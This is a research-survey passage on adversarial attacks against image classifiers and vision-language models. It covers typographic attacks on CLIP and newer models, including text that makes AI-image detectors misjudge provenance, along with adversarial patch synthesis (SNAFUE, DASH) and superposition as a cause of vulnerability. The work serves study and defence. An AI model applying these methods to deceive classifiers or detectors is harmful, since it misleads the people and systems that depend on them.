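The waste container neuron allows a more specific test because it is polysemantic and also responds to necklaces. If it has a positive weight on the "necklace" class, writing "trash" on a photograph should raise that class's score too. Someone who knew only that CLIP can read would have no reason to expect this, so a rise would be evidence for the description of the neuron.

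### Spelling and meaning

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variants of the attack by hand and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". They report single examples without success rates, but the examples show some of the attack's limits. Writing "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T car made CLIP less confident but didn't change its answer, while "oxcart" in larger letters did. CLIP classified an empty crossword puzzle as "meat loaf" when those words were written across it, but when other words filled the background, "meat loaf" had to be written in large letters to have the same effect.

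In some of the examples, CLIP seems to match the spelling of the written word more than its meaning. It classified an apple with "beetle" written on it as a "bee", although ImageNet has several classes of beetle. A neuron that detects insects in general should have favoured those classes at least as much as "bee". CLIP also classified a picture of a spider's web with the word "web" in it as "web site".

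Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested spelling and meaning separately. To test meaning, they made an image of each class name in plain letters and used only the image encoder to find which of these images was closest to a photograph. This method picked the right word for 15.6% of scene photographs from Places365 and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. The encoder therefore links a picture of a word with pictures of the thing it names, but this link is much weaker than the usual one between a photograph and a class name in the text encoder. Using the text encoder, CLIP picked the right class for 39.5% of the Places365 photographs and 63.4% of the ImageNet photographs.

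One test of spelling used random strings of three to eight letters. Given an image of such a string, CLIP identified the right one among 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. The strings almost certainly didn't appear in CLIP's training photographs, and they have no meaning that a concept neuron could represent, so CLIP must encode something about the letters themselves.

The researchers then tried to separate the two abilities. They trained a matrix $W$ that maps an image embedding $\mathbf{u}$, a list of 512 numbers, to a shorter list $W\mathbf{u}$. For the version they called "forget to spell", training pulled a photograph with text on it towards the same photograph without text and towards the correct label, and pushed it away from the written string. An extra term in the loss,

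$$R(W) = \|I - WW^{\top}\|$$

is zero when the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and of length 1. The matrix then simply keeps some directions of the space and discards the rest, without stretching anything.

CLIP recognised the object in 49.4% of 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. Applying the "forget to spell" projection to its embedding raised this to 77.2%, even though the text in the projection's training images was all computer-drawn. The projection also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the directions it discarded carried some useful information about objects. Still, the gain on the labelled photographs implies that the written word "spider" and a photograph of a spider don't have exactly the same effect on the embedding, since otherwise no projection could remove one and keep the other.

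In the same experiments, random words and nonsense strings on ImageNet images reduced the original model's accuracy from 56.7% to 33.0%, so even irrelevant text does harm. A test of a typographic attack therefore needs a control with irrelevant text to show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the word's meaning. The success rates for "trash" and the dollar signs are less open to this objection, because irrelevant text would rarely make the model predict "piggy bank" in particular.

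Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) presented a stronger challenge to the idea of shared concepts in *Language-biased image classification*. They borrowed a test from psychology, where people are slower to name a picture with a wrong word on it, especially if the word is related to the picture. They put 150 words, some naming broad categories and others specific ones, on 274 photographs and counted how often CLIP's answer changed. When the word was one of the possible answers, CLIP's answer changed in 92.8% of cases for broad categories and 74.0% for specific ones. When the word wasn't an option, the answer still changed in 28% to 41% of cases, and some of the new answers were related in meaning to the word.

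Unlike in people, it made no difference whether the word was close in meaning to the picture. Partly from this result and partly from comparing the encoder's internal representations, Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP doesn't represent written words and images in a shared way. The first result alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, since a finance neuron that responds to dollar signs should push CLIP towards "piggy bank" whatever the photograph shows. The conclusion also seems too strong given that Materzyńska and colleagues matched 10% to 16% of photographs to written class names. Both groups mainly studied a different version of CLIP from the one with the finance neuron. Most plausibly, some neurons respond to both the word and the thing, but much of the effect of written text comes through directions that encode spelling. If so, an attack can work very well and still provide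 little evidence about any multimodal neuron.

### How vulnerable newer models are

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) still mentions multimodal neurons as a possible cause, and predicts that models containing CLIP's image encoder will inherit the weakness. Many later vision-language models connect such an encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

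Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they covered the word in a copy of each photograph. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. The handwriting lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points. The table lists some of these models, then models that can answer in text.

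| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP classified about two in three photographs as the written word. The LLaVA models use the same image encoder, but the largest was right 84.9% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information about the object for a good language model to identify it.

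Training data also makes a large difference. Models with an identical design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% depending on the dataset. Filtering a dataset with OpenAI's CLIP, to keep the images it scored as matching their captions, reduced the accuracy of a model trained on that dataset from 88.7% to 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passes on CLIP's own weakness to typographic attacks. It probably favours images that show part of the caption as text, and training on those would reward a model more for reading text.

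Some commercial models now handle misleading sticky notes easily, but other typographic attacks are harder for them. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found in *QuISE* that GPT-4.1-mini was right on 99.1% of the handwritten SCAM photographs. Its accuracy fell to 86.8% when a planning program fitted the misleading text into the scene, and to 54.8% on self-generated attacks, in which a vision-language model proposed the misleading text. The open model InternVL3.5-8B scored 78.7%, 59.3% and 4.5% on the same three tests.

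Lu and colleagues also edited the attack text to see what makes it work. On 600 attacked images, two open models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring it or using another font, raised this to 64.6%. Changing its content raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. This suggests that the text's content matters more than its appearance, but two of the five content edits removed the text, so part of the larger gain comes from removing the attack rather than changing what it says.

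Larger models aren't always more accurate under typographic attack. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a defence that weakens parts of the image encoder, but it also reports how undefended models answered questions about images with misleading text. Qwen3-VL answered 70.1% correctly in its 8B version and 65.0% in its 30B version. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% in the smaller version tested and 53.1% in the larger one. Gemma 3 scored 44.4% at 4B and 48.2% at 12B. Some of the errors would have happened without the misleading text, so these scores measure accuracy under attack, not how much the text reduced it.

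More recent commercial models remain vulnerable when the answer isn't clear from the picture alone. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (September 2026) wrote a false answer at the top of each image and asked models whether the image was a real photograph or AI-generated. As a control, which the 2021 test lacked, they also tried two random words in the same place. The table shows, for one of their two datasets, how often each text reversed a correct verdict.

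| Text on the image | GPT-5.4, real to fake | GPT-5.4, fake to real | Claude Sonnet 5, real to fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| The false answer | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| A file path containing the false answer | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |

The control shows that most of the effect comes from what the text says. A file path implying that the image was fake readily misled the models, while one implying that it was real had little effect. In 42 of 48 comparisons, three open models that can answer either directly or after written reasoning were easier to mislead when they reasoned first.

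These mistakes differ from classifying a dog as a piggy bank. A label or file path on an image can be real evidence of where the image came from, and a careful person might give it some weight too. A model can therefore be misled because it treats the text as evidence, even if it never confuses a written word with the thing the word stands for. The models were also poor at this task without any text, recognising fewer than half of the fake images in this dataset.

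## Synthesised patches retested with natural objects

Most of the image attacks described so far began with a claim about a neuron, but a researcher can also begin with the attack. An optimiser makes a picture that fools the model, a person guesses what in the picture fooled it, and a second attack with a real object tests the guess. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for classifiers trained on ImageNet in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. The resulting interpretations, such as "coloured balls push a photograph of a bee towards 'fly'", describe the model as a whole and don't identify the units responsible.

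### Making a patch with an image generator

Pixel-level optimisation usually produces static that people cannot interpret, so Casper and colleagues used an image model called BigGAN. Its generator turns random numbers into a picture, and its discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Changing the activations in the middle of the generator alters shapes and textures in the picture instead of single pixels.

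The optimiser adds a change $\delta$ to those activations, the generator turns the result into a square patch, and a program pastes the patch into a photograph. The best $\delta$ is the one that makes this quantity smallest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(C(a),\,y\big) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\Big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

Here $a$ is the finished image, made by pasting the patch into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $y$ is the target class, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to $y$, so it is near 0 when the attack works and large when it fails. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over randomly drawn photographs, transformations and locations, so the patch has to work in many photographs, at different locations, and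 despite blur, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective.

The second part of the loss makes the patch readable and disguises its target:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}}(p) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(p)\big) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{CE}}\big(C'(p),\,y\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the patch on its own, $C'$ is an auxiliary classifier, and the $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

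- $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it discourages fine-grained noise.
- $L_{\text{fake}}$ is high when the discriminator classifies the patch as generated, so this term favours patches that look real.
- $H$ is the entropy of the auxiliary classifier's answer. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one class, so the patch should look like some definite thing. The optimiser is free to settle on any class.
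- The last term has a minus sign, so it favours patches that don't look like the target. If $C'$ gives the target class a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.61, and subtracting the larger number gives the lower loss.

For $C'$, the researchers used networks trained to resist pixel-level attacks, because these produced patches that were easier to interpret. The disguise is meant to help people learn which realistic features can mislead the model.

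Casper and colleagues also tried replacing a region inside a generated image, and cutting out the altered area to use as an irregularly shaped patch. The square patches generally worked best.

### How well the patches work

In the main experiment, the researchers attacked a ResNet-50 with patches that covered 1/16 of the image. They compared the full method with six versions that each lacked some part of it, such as the generator or one of the disguise terms. For each version, they made patches for random target classes until they had 250 disguised ones, meaning the ResNet-50 didn't assign the target class to the patch alone. For each patch, they averaged the target class's probability over 100 photographs containing it. This average, the target confidence, varied widely within every version, largely because some classes are easier to target than others. The version that optimised pixels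 without a generator or disguise terms was the least effective.

As a baseline, the researchers used ordinary photographs of the target class as patches. The mean target confidence was 0.0024, or 0.0018 with crops from the centre of such photographs. Uniform guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.001. A small picture of the target therefore has almost no effect, so the synthetic patches can't work just by containing one. Something in them influences the model far more than a real example of the target does, which makes the patches harder to explain. It could be an exaggerated version of what people see in the patch or a pattern that people overlook.

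The disguises were imperfect. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size, but it also has some of a pufferfish's colouring and patterning. When the patch is small, the crane's details may fade and the pufferfish pattern may dominate. Casper and colleagues point out that people notice such a pattern much more easily if they already know the target.

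They also tested printed patches beside real objects. They made 100 more patches with the full method, printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a backpack. The network had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean target confidence was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. That mean was more than half of what the same patches had achieved on the computer. With a standard deviation this large, some photographs must have scored above 0.6 and others below 0.2.

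Printing and photographing a picture changes every pixel value, so these patches must work through sturdier patterns, such as a texture or a combination of colours, rather than a delicate arrangement of pixels. Such patterns could survive the camera and still go unnoticed by a person.

### Coloured balls and a traffic light

Casper and colleagues made patches that cause a network to classify photographs of bees as flies. The patches seemed to show coloured balls. This could mean that the network treats a bee plus coloured balls as a fly, but an optimised patch also contains much that a person describing it would not mention. The researchers asked whether such patches fool the network through their visible content or through "hidden motifs".

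Real objects contain nothing added by an optimiser, so they can help show whether a synthesised patch works because of its visible motif. The researchers looked for motifs in the patches that resemble natural objects, then pasted photographs of such objects into other images. In one case, pasting in a traffic light changed the network's classification from a bee with 55% confidence to a fly with 97% confidence.

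The patches for this test were made without the disguise terms, so they might have contained parts of flies. That matters little here, since a traffic light isn't a fly. The result is good evidence that something about traffic lights pushes the classification of this photograph towards "fly". The coloured circles are the best candidate, because they are the reason for choosing a traffic light, but it also has a dark casing and bright spots. Pasting in balls, buttons and sweets, which share the circles but not the casing, would show whether the circles have this effect without the casing.

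The traffic light gives only indirect evidence about the synthetic patch. A patch can contain coloured balls that have some effect and a hidden pattern that accounts for most of the patch's effect. This possibility matters for explaining why the patch is so powerful, but not for finding out which real objects confuse the model.

How impressive the example is also depends on how many others the researchers tried. They allowed themselves ten natural patches per attack, tested on 50 photographs of the source class (the photographs' true class), and published the six photographs in which the target confidence rose most. Their average confidences cover only those six, which shows how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. Still, stating the number of attempts is an improvement on how Mu and Andreas presented their edited photographs.

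The lack of a control is a more serious gap. Bees and flies are similar classes, and the network's confidence in "bee" was already only 55%, so almost any distracting object might have shifted some of the photographs towards "fly". A control could test this by pasting in ten objects chosen by somebody who hadn't seen the synthetic patches, and comparing the most effective of them with the traffic light.

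Casper and colleagues compared their patches with feature visualisation, the technique that suggested the baseball in the activation atlas. For each class, they synthesised six images that strongly activate the class's output. The "fly" images showed little sign of traffic lights. The researchers had also found that pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could make the network classify it as an African elephant, but the synthesised African elephants were no bluer than the Indian ones. Their explanation is that feature visualisation shows what is typical of a class, while a patch optimised on photographs of bees shows what turns a bee into a fly. This makes sense, particularly for similar classes, whose typical features largely overlap. However, the comparison depends on the researchers' own reading of a few dozen images.

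### SNAFUE

In the traffic light experiment, a person had to notice the balls, think of traffic lights and find a picture of one. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* automated these steps with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). It compares pictures by the activations they cause in the model under attack, in this case a ResNet-18. For each pair of a source class and a target class, the method works as follows:

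1. Make 30 synthetic patches with an image generator and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these ten and 265,457 natural images through the model, and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Find the 300 natural images with the highest cosine similarity to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out images for which the target class is among the model's top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target confidence most.

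Before step 3, SNAFUE gives more weight to the more effective synthetic patches and to activations the patches share. If an activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across the ten patches, its weight is $1 - s/\mu$, or zero if that is negative.

Matching by activations is a clever response to the worry that the synthetic patches work through patterns people can't see. Any such pattern should still affect the activations, so the search can look for natural images that have the same effect, without anyone having to guess what the pattern is.

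The researchers first repeated all nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three each from the activation atlas, from Hernandez and colleagues, and from the 2021 work on synthetic patches. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled the objects people had chosen. This makes it less likely that the original attacks depended on one lucky picture. But the nine pairs of classes were already known to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often a search succeeds on a new pair.

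Two larger experiments address that question. In one, the researchers used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source, with the five classes the model most often confuses it with as targets. In the other, they tried to make the model classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for something else is dangerous.

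| Result for natural patches | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes attacked | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The success rate is the share of patched photographs that the model assigns to the target class, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. Among the best patches for each similar pair, 963 of 5,000 (about 19%) reached a success rate of 50%. These patches covered more of the image than the earlier ones, about 15% instead of 1/16.

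For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these patches, 10.4% reached 50%. SNAFUE's patches reached 50% about two thirds as often, which is a high rate for pictures that the model doesn't associate with the target when they appear alone.

That control shows how strong the patches are, but not whether the synthetic ones helped to find them. Step 4 picks the best ten of 300 by trial, and even 300 random images might include some that work well between classes the model already confuses. A fair comparison would screen 300 random natural images that pass the same filter. In one of the paper's own checks, screening more natural images improved the final patches, but varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among the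 synthetic patches, which is plausible, but the same result would appear if the screening accounted for much of the patches' strength. To get more variety, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the generator to produce a range of patches instead of one at a time. Their paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also reports a human trial of these methods.

The clothing experiment gives the best reason to take hidden patterns seriously. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, while only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The synthetic patches seem to have owed much of their strength to something that natural objects have only weakly or not at all. The collection of natural images may have lacked the right objects, or the search may have missed them, but that seems less likely with more than a quarter of a million images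 to choose from. It would be a mistake to draw an interpretation from such a patch without running the second attack.

### Reading the natural patches

With SNAFUE, the interpretation comes at the end, when a person looks at the ten selected pictures and says what they have in common. Sometimes this is easy:

- Cats make the model classify envelopes as cartons.
- Young children turn a "bicycle built for two" into a tricycle.
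- Patches showing red or orange cars lead to the answer "fiddler crab".
- Black and white birds lead to "killer whale".

The researchers attribute the first two errors to biases in the dataset and the other two to how the model represents things. Cats like sitting in boxes, so photographs of cartons probably contain more cats than photographs of envelopes do.

Other sets are hard to interpret. Ten pictures caused redbones to be misclassified as vizslas, another breed of brown dog. Various pictures in the set shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these might have caused the error. For one pair of insects, the ten pictures had no visible similarity. The filter also let some unhelpful patches through. To make hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants, which are a separate class but an unsurprising cause of the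 mistake.

Automatic captions didn't solve the problem. The researchers used one model to caption each picture and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children but mostly failed for the other three sets. For example, the summary for the black and white birds mentioned birds but not their colours.

Even when the pictures are easy to describe, the description is a hypothesis. SNAFUE selected the ten cat pictures because they fooled the model, and other cat pictures may have failed. Testing the description "cats" would require unscreened cat pictures, along with pictures of other furry animals.

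In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) matched natural images to a model's activations without making synthetic patches. They took images that the model assigns to one class, weighted the activations by how much they support that class, and summarised them as six typical activation vectors. For each vector, they found the most similar crop among images that the model assigns to other classes, then stacked the six crops into one picture and ran the model on it. For "basketball", the crops came from images classified as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, and the model classified the combined picture as a basketball.

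This worked for 71.0% of the 1,000 classes with a standard ResNet-50 and for 42.9% with a version trained to resist adversarial inputs. Using activations from an earlier layer of the standard model lowered the rate to 30.0%. These rates may include correct answers, because the filter removes images by the model's answer rather than their true label, so some crops may show a real basketball that the model had missed. The task is also easier than SNAFUE's, since the stacked picture contains nothing that supports another class. Even so, the result suggests that matching by activations can often work without an optimised patch.

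### Successors that use diffusion models

Newer work has replaced BigGAN with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Much of this research aims only to attack models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several methods that use diffusion models to fool object detectors with patches or whole-image changes. An attacker can use these methods without knowing why they work.

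Others use diffusion models to make the synthetic picture easier to interpret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry that used a diffusion model to redraw a synthesised patch with the help of a generated caption. Redrawing makes the picture clearer but can add details that played no part in the original attack. Another team in the competition kept its constraints on the image weak to avoid a similar problem.

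Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, objected that a pasted patch doesn't fit the scene around it and so makes an unrealistic picture. They optimised the inputs of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate whole images on which two classifiers disagree. If $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a class $y$, the search maximises

$$p_f(y \mid \text{image}) - p_g(y \mid \text{image})$$

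Using a CLIP model as the first classifier and an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the second revealed several errors that are easy to describe. The CLIP model classified a waffle as a "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and a stone arch bridge as a "steel arch bridge". The researchers think these errors come from how CLIP's text encoder combines the words in a class name.

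They then searched a large collection of internet images for phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", and found real photographs that caused the same errors. This tests the description more directly than SNAFUE does, because the words determine which photographs come up. The published photographs are again a handful of examples, but the bridge error was also measured on ordinary test images. ImageNet labels stone arch bridges "viaduct", and the CLIP model classified 14% of the viaducts in the validation set as steel arch bridges.

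The same three researchers extended the idea to vision-language models. In *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), the diffusion model generates an image for which the vision-language model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no leopard. For a generated image $q$, the optimiser minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q) \; - \; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q)\big)$$

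The first term is small when the model outputs "yes", and the second is small when the detector has low confidence that the object is present. This second term stops the optimiser from simply drawing a leopard, and serves the same purpose as the disguise term in the 2021 patches.

DASH uses the generated images only as search queries. It makes 50 for each of 380 kinds of object and retrieves the 20 real images most similar to each from a collection of billions. It keeps the images in which the model reports the object but the detector doesn't find it, then searches for more images similar to each of these and groups the successes into clusters. PaliGemma reported a leopard in one cluster of bead images, and another model reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet.

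Unlike the earlier studies, Augustin and colleagues also ran the search with queries chosen without looking at the model. They asked a language model for 50 descriptions of scenes that might make an AI model wrongly report the object, and used these as the queries. The table shows how many clusters each kind of query led to.

| Vision-language model | From guessed descriptions | From optimised images |
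|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 2,001 | 3,229 |

Searching with the guesses alone turned up many errors, mostly ones with an obvious explanation, such as sheet music leading to "cello". Searching with the optimised images turned up more errors, and these were stranger. Part of the gain may come from searching with images instead of text, because the two kinds of query retrieve different things. Searching with the diffusion model's images from before the optimisation would show how much.

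Since the detector can miss an object, the researchers manually checked ten random PaliGemma images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images and 7.8% were ambiguous, so the remaining 87% were real errors. Across 11 versions of the question, the models still answered yes to between 72% and 82% of the images on average. The images caused errors less often in other models, about 18% of the time in Qwen2-VL-72B and about 11% in Llama 3.2-VL, so many of the clusters reflect quirks of particular models.

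There are thousands of clusters, averaging about 40 to 57 real images each, so neither a hidden pattern nor one lucky photograph can explain these errors. The proposed explanations are less certain. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the beads fool the model because one type of bead has a leopard pattern, but the beads in the cluster aren't of that type. The clusters also contain only images that fooled the model, so their size doesn't show how many similar pictures of beads the model got right.

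*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) left even less room for hidden patterns by optimising the words of the prompt. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the optimiser changes the words in the blanks so that the image activates a chosen class or neuron more strongly. It can change textures and colours only by choosing different words. The method can therefore find only features that the language model has a word for, and a detector of vertical rails might come out as "fence" or "ladder". Another model then captions the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. A researcher could test each description in the report as DiG-IN did, by searching for real photographs that fit it.

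## Adversarial images from overlapping concepts, compared with controls

When a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, a picture of one can raise the model's score for the other. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used this to mass-produce images that fool CLIP. They also compared their attack with three controls, which the people who pasted igloos and laundry machines into photographs by hand did not do. Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect such attacks to work.

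### How overlap produces a wrong reading

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Let each feature $i$ have a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$ in the current input, so that the layer's activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers can read off feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

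$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The term $a_j$ is the true signal, and the sum is interference. The dot product $v_j \cdot v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions.

In an invented example, a model's directions for "deer" and "bare branches" have a cosine of 0.3, and its direction for "dog" is at right angles to both. A photograph shows a dog half hidden behind bare branches, and the model represents the dog with a strength of 2 and the branches with a strength of 8. The photograph contains no deer, but the branches add 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the "deer" reading. The "dog" reading is 2, so a model that chooses the label with the higher reading classifies the photograph as "deer".

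Interference can also build up from many sources. Eight features, each with a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.3, would add the same 2.4, even if they were unrelated to one another. A person looking at the picture would have no idea why the model detected a deer.

Training can leave such overlaps in place when the features are rare. If hidden dogs and dense branches seldom occur together, the mistake adds little to the training loss, and the layer can represent another feature. The network can also subtract a constant from each reading and replace negative results with zero. Subtracting 1 would remove an interference of 0.9, but not one of 2.4. An attacker looks for combinations that were rare in the training data.

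But real deer often stand among branches, so a model may have learned to treat branches as evidence of deer. It would then give the same wrong answer even if it had enough dimensions for both concepts.

### Small networks with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data, where they knew every feature. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter list $Wx$ and then tried to rebuild the original:

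$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Row $i$ of $W^{\top}W$ shows how each input feature affects the reading of feature $i$. The first row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$ without superposition and looks more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$ with it. The networks used superposition when most features were absent from most inputs, but represented only the most important features when features were common.

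An attacker can use the small entries to choose what to change. The most efficient way to alter the reading of feature $i$ is to change the input in proportion to row $i$, which means adding or removing a little of every overlapping feature. Elhage and colleagues limited the change to 10% of the average input's length and used the most damaging of these attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers still hesitated to apply this result to real models, because there are convincing explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

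The experiment has a possible confounder. To vary the amount of superposition, the researchers varied how rare the features were, which also changed the inputs they attacked. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran a larger version with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and argued that rarer features should if anything make a network look safer, since fewer of its outputs are active. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones. This reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, at every level of rarity. (Elhage and colleagues had tried it too, but needed attacks 80% as long as the input itself to remove superposition completely.)

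Even in these networks, the amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the input contains evidence for $k$ classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network had to squeeze this evidence through $m$ numbers. Since the researchers knew the rule, they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. With $m = k$, each class could have a direction to itself, and 1,000 attempts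 produced no adversarial example. With $m$ smaller than $k$, attacks succeeded. The best small change for moving the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and each $w$ is the direction along which the network reads a class. An ordinary gradient-based attack found changes whose cosine similarity with this formula was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes.

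This match is much weaker evidence for interference than the absence of successful attacks at $m = k$. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, so an attack that follows the gradient should come close to it whether or not the classes overlap.

Results from the same networks suggest why attacks often transfer from one model to another. Networks with different random starting points arranged their class directions almost identically when neighbouring classes tended to occur together, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. A similar effect could explain why the photograph with blue water fooled all four of the networks that Mu and Andreas tested.

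### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. If attacks exploit overlaps, an attack that turns a truck into a car should also shift the scores of other classes, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap with those of "truck" and "car". In one example, the attack lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and observed shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

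Some of that difference follows from the geometry. If the class directions were spread evenly around a circle, a push in a random direction that merely favoured "car" over "truck" would give a correlation of about 0.6 on average. The result of 0.89 is clearly higher, but it should be compared with 0.6, not zero. The two-dimensional layer also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that vulnerability requires it.

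Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 models that other researchers had trained against attacks of various strengths. They couldn't change superposition directly in models of this size, so they trained SAEs on the models' activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for the amount of superposition. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. Another possible cause is that robust models ignore fine textures, which would make their activations simpler and easier to reconstruct however much the remaining features overlap.

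Attacked images also activated more latents. In the model's last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, and images from a strong attack activated 351. A simpler attack barely changed the average, at 128. Interference would explain the large rise, but the SAEs were trained on ordinary images, so any unfamiliar activation vector might take more latents to reconstruct. Images with equally strong random noise would be a useful control.

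*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, a result that fits the theory less well. The paper estimates the effective number of features from how activity is spread across SAE latents. With adversarial training, this number can grow when the task is simple for the network's size, and it shrinks when the task is demanding. If adversarial examples came mainly from the amount of superposition, training against them should always reduce it. A weaker version of the theory could still be true, in which training makes the overlaps less harmful without making them fewer.

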